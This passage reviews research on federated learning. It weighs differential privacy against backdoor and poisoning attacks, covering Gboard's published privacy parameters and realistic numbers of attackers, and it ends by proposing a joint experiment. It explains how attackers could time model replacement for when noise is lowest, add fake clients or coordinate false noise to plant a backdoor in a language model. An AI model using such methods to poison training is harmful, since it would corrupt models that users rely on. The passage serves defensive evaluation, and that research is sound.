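The $\delta$ values differ too. Xie and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.0029 for their 200-client tests, following a rule based on the number of clients. A procedure that published each client's data with probability 0.29% would meet that standard, and would expose at least one of the 200 clients 44% of the time. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this way, but the formal guarantee is weaker than $\varepsilon$ alone suggests.

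### What the tests leave out

Naseri and colleagues tried their privacy attacks on the Reddit word-prediction task that they had also used to test backdoors. The attacks barely worked and the models did not converge, so the researchers tested privacy on other data sets. The best-known deployed federated learning systems also do word prediction.

A defence designed by Wei and colleagues shows why separate tests can mislead. Gradients leak most in early rounds, so the defence adds more noise early and less later. In their tests on handwritten digits, constant noise lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 95.6%, and declining noise lowered it only to 97.7%. Both kinds of noise kept the error of gradient inversion far above the level that counted as a successful reconstruction.

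Wei and colleagues recommend reducing the noise over the course of training to defend against poisoning as well. But model replacement works best late in training, when this schedule adds the least noise, and an attacker who knows the schedule could wait until then. Testing this requires an attacker who can choose when to attack. The method also sets its noise partly from the lengths of private gradients, but the usual DP proof needs a bound that doesn't depend on private data, so the stated $\varepsilon$ needs a separate justification.

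A high attack success rate can also be misleading. In one test by Li and colleagues at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, obedient attackers succeeded 99.96% of the time, but the model classified only 11.35% of ordinary digits correctly. A model that answered "1" to every image would have exactly this accuracy, because 11.35% of the MNIST test images are 1s. If "1" was the attacker's label, such a model would also give the attacker's answer every time without any backdoor. Li and colleagues say that the low accuracy limits the practical relevance of these results. The safest check is to run the same triggered images through a model trained without attackers.

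An attack can cause severe privacy leaks even when its average accuracy is close to guessing. Naseri and colleagues found that a malicious client's accuracy was 52% under central DP and 55% under local DP. Suppose an attacker judges whether each of 1,000 records was in the training data, and half of them were. If it recognises 40 members almost without error and guesses on the other 960 records, it scores 52%. If it recognises 100 of the 500 members and guesses on the rest, it scores 55%.

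The formal guarantee doesn't rule this out, because at the $\varepsilon$ of 5.8 used for central DP, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% could still find up to 33% of members. Tramèr and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting how many members an attack finds at that false positive rate.

Most of the tests also use small image data sets and small models. Li and colleagues used only a random 5% of the tweets in Sentiment140. The Reddit test, which uses a language model with 10 million weights, is closer to a real application.

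Chai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations*, argue that researchers should test every new system for accuracy, efficiency, security and privacy, because improving one often harms another. They say the main obstacle is the amount of work this takes, and they offer a testing platform, FedEval, to reduce it. When they discuss trade-offs, they group security with privacy and weigh the pair against accuracy and efficiency, but they don't weigh security against privacy.

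Chai and colleagues also suggest that when a method improves only one or two goals, its designers can show by analysis that the other goals are unaffected and rely on earlier results for those. This shortcut would be risky for a backdoor filter, which can leave accuracy unchanged while changing whose updates the server sees or how many it averages.

### What deployed systems publish

Xie and colleagues name Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri as deployed examples of federated learning with DP. Google has published more detail about its keyboard models than most companies have about any federated system.

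In *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022), McMahan and Thakurta describe a Spanish next-word model trained on phones. About 6,500 devices took part in each of 2,000 rounds. The server clipped updates and added noise to protect everything a device contributed. They state the guarantee in a different form of DP, with a parameter $\rho$ of 0.81. A standard conversion gives

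$$\varepsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

which is about 9.4 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$, and a tighter conversion gives 8.9.

A year later, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reported more than twenty deployed models with $\rho$ between 0.2 and 2, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 4 to 15 at the same $\delta$. By then, all of Gboard's neural next-word models had DP guarantees. Only two of the models in the paper also used secure aggregation. In *Advances in Private Training for Production On-Device Language Models* (2024), Google reported more than thirty models with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69.

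These values of $\delta$ are far stricter than those in the academic tests, but most of the $\varepsilon$ values are too large to certify any protection against backdoors. Under Xie and colleagues' formula, certifying protection against $k$ malicious devices requires the model's confidence in its top answer to be more than $e^{2k\varepsilon}$ times its confidence in the runner-up. At $\varepsilon = 8.9$, this factor is 54 million for one device. At $\varepsilon = 0.994$, it is only 7.3 for one device but 430 million for ten. Clipping and noise may still stop real attacks, as they did in experiments, but most of the published privacy guarantees are too weak to ensure this.

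When the server adds the noise, users have to trust Google to add it and to discard the individual updates. Trusted hardware addresses this weakness. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a design where devices send encrypted data that only approved, publicly inspectable programs can process inside trusted execution environments. In 2025, Google announced it had used this approach in Gboard to discover new words. That task involves counting words, not training a model, so it doesn't show how well the hardware would work with a backdoor filter.

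The masking that Li and colleagues found doesn't apply to the Gboard design described in 2022, where only the server adds noise. It could matter for hospitals that don't trust their server and add their own noise.

In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (2020), Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues at Google tested privacy by adding simulated devices holding made-up phrases to the training of a real keyboard model, then checking whether the model had memorised the phrases. The same method could also measure backdoors, because a model that learns to complete a planted phrase has done much the same as one with a word-prediction backdoor.

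### How many attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that most poisoning research assumes far too many compromised clients. In systems with millions of phones, they think an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients, or control the training software on at most 0.01%. The papers they criticise typically assume 20% to 50%. They found that simple defences such as norm bounding made federated learning highly robust when the percentages were realistic.

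Six attackers among 30 clients is 2,000 times the 0.01% limit for attackers who control the software, and one in 24 is about 400 times the limit. In a round of 6,500 phones, a 0.01% share means an average of 0.65 attackers. About 48% of rounds would include at least one attacker, and about 14% would include the two or more that RING needs. The lowest share Li and colleagues tested, 5%, is still 500 times the limit. At that share, RING succeeded 54% to 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, but with $\varepsilon = 20$ and the same low accuracy on ordinary images as in the main tests.

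Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that degrade the whole model, so their findings don't rule out planting a backdoor with 0.01% of clients. A backdoor on rare inputs is especially hard to rule out because honest updates barely counteract it.

Another reply is that attackers don't have to take over other people's phones. In *MPAF* (2022), Cao and Gong agree that compromising a large share of real clients is unrealistic, and propose adding fake ones instead. How easy this is depends on how the operator checks devices. In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues describe how Google uses an Android feature to verify that devices and apps are genuine. This should stop simple emulators, but an attacker could still buy real phones.

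The argument that malicious clients make up only a small share also doesn't apply to small federations, where one malicious hospital in ten is a 10% share. Contracts and audits may make such an attack unlikely, but researchers can't dismiss it based on population size. For phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues make a strong case that the share is small, so results with 20% malicious clients are best read as stress tests.

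### An experiment that measures both threats

A useful joint experiment would train the same word-prediction model under every combination of defences. It could use Reddit comments from 50,000 users as clients, 1,000 of them per round, and a model with a million weights. The defences would vary in three ways:

| Defence | Settings |
|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | Neither; clipping only; clipping with server noise; clipping with client noise |
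| Backdoor filter | Off; on |
| Individual updates | Visible to the server; hidden from it |

This gives 16 systems. Where the filter is on and the updates are hidden, trusted hardware would run the filter and release only the total. Each system would train with no attackers, with 0.1% attackers and with 20% attackers. Running each combination five times makes 240 training runs.

The two noise settings should add the same total noise to the global model. When the clients add it, each of the 1,000 clients uses about 1/32 of the standard deviation that the server would use, and the server replaces the noise lost when the filter removes a client. If the server's noise has a standard deviation equal to the clipping bound, each client's noise vector is still about 32 times as long as the longest permitted update. A filter would therefore receive very noisy updates when the clients add the noise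 and clean updates when the server does.

To measure privacy, the researchers would write 20,000 made-up phrases and toss a coin for each to decide whether to give it to an honest client. The server would use whatever it can see to guess which phrases were in the data, and a malicious client would try to do the same using only the global models. The main result would be the share of included phrases identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which allows about ten false alarms among the 10,000 or so phrases left out. The researchers would run a second test on ordinary comments to see whether the results hold for less unusual text.

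The attackers would try to make the model complete a rare sentence with a chosen word. They would know which defences are on and choose when to attack. Where clients add noise, the attackers could add it honestly, skip it or coordinate false noise, and the researchers would report the most successful strategy. The runs without attackers would show how often the model gives the chosen word anyway.

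Suppose the backdoor succeeds 90% of the time with no defence, 45% with noise alone and 30% with the filter alone. Noise halves the success rate and the filter cuts it to a third, so if the two defences work independently, together they should reduce it to 15%. If the success rate with both defences is 15% with server noise but 40% with client noise, the difference is due to masking.

The same runs would show how much privacy is lost by using the filter. Without the filter, the server can use secure aggregation and see only sums of updates, but it has to see individual updates to run the filter. If the server finds 2% of the phrases from the sums and 20% from individual updates, using the filter has exposed another 18% of the phrases. Running the filter in trusted hardware would show how much of that loss is avoidable.
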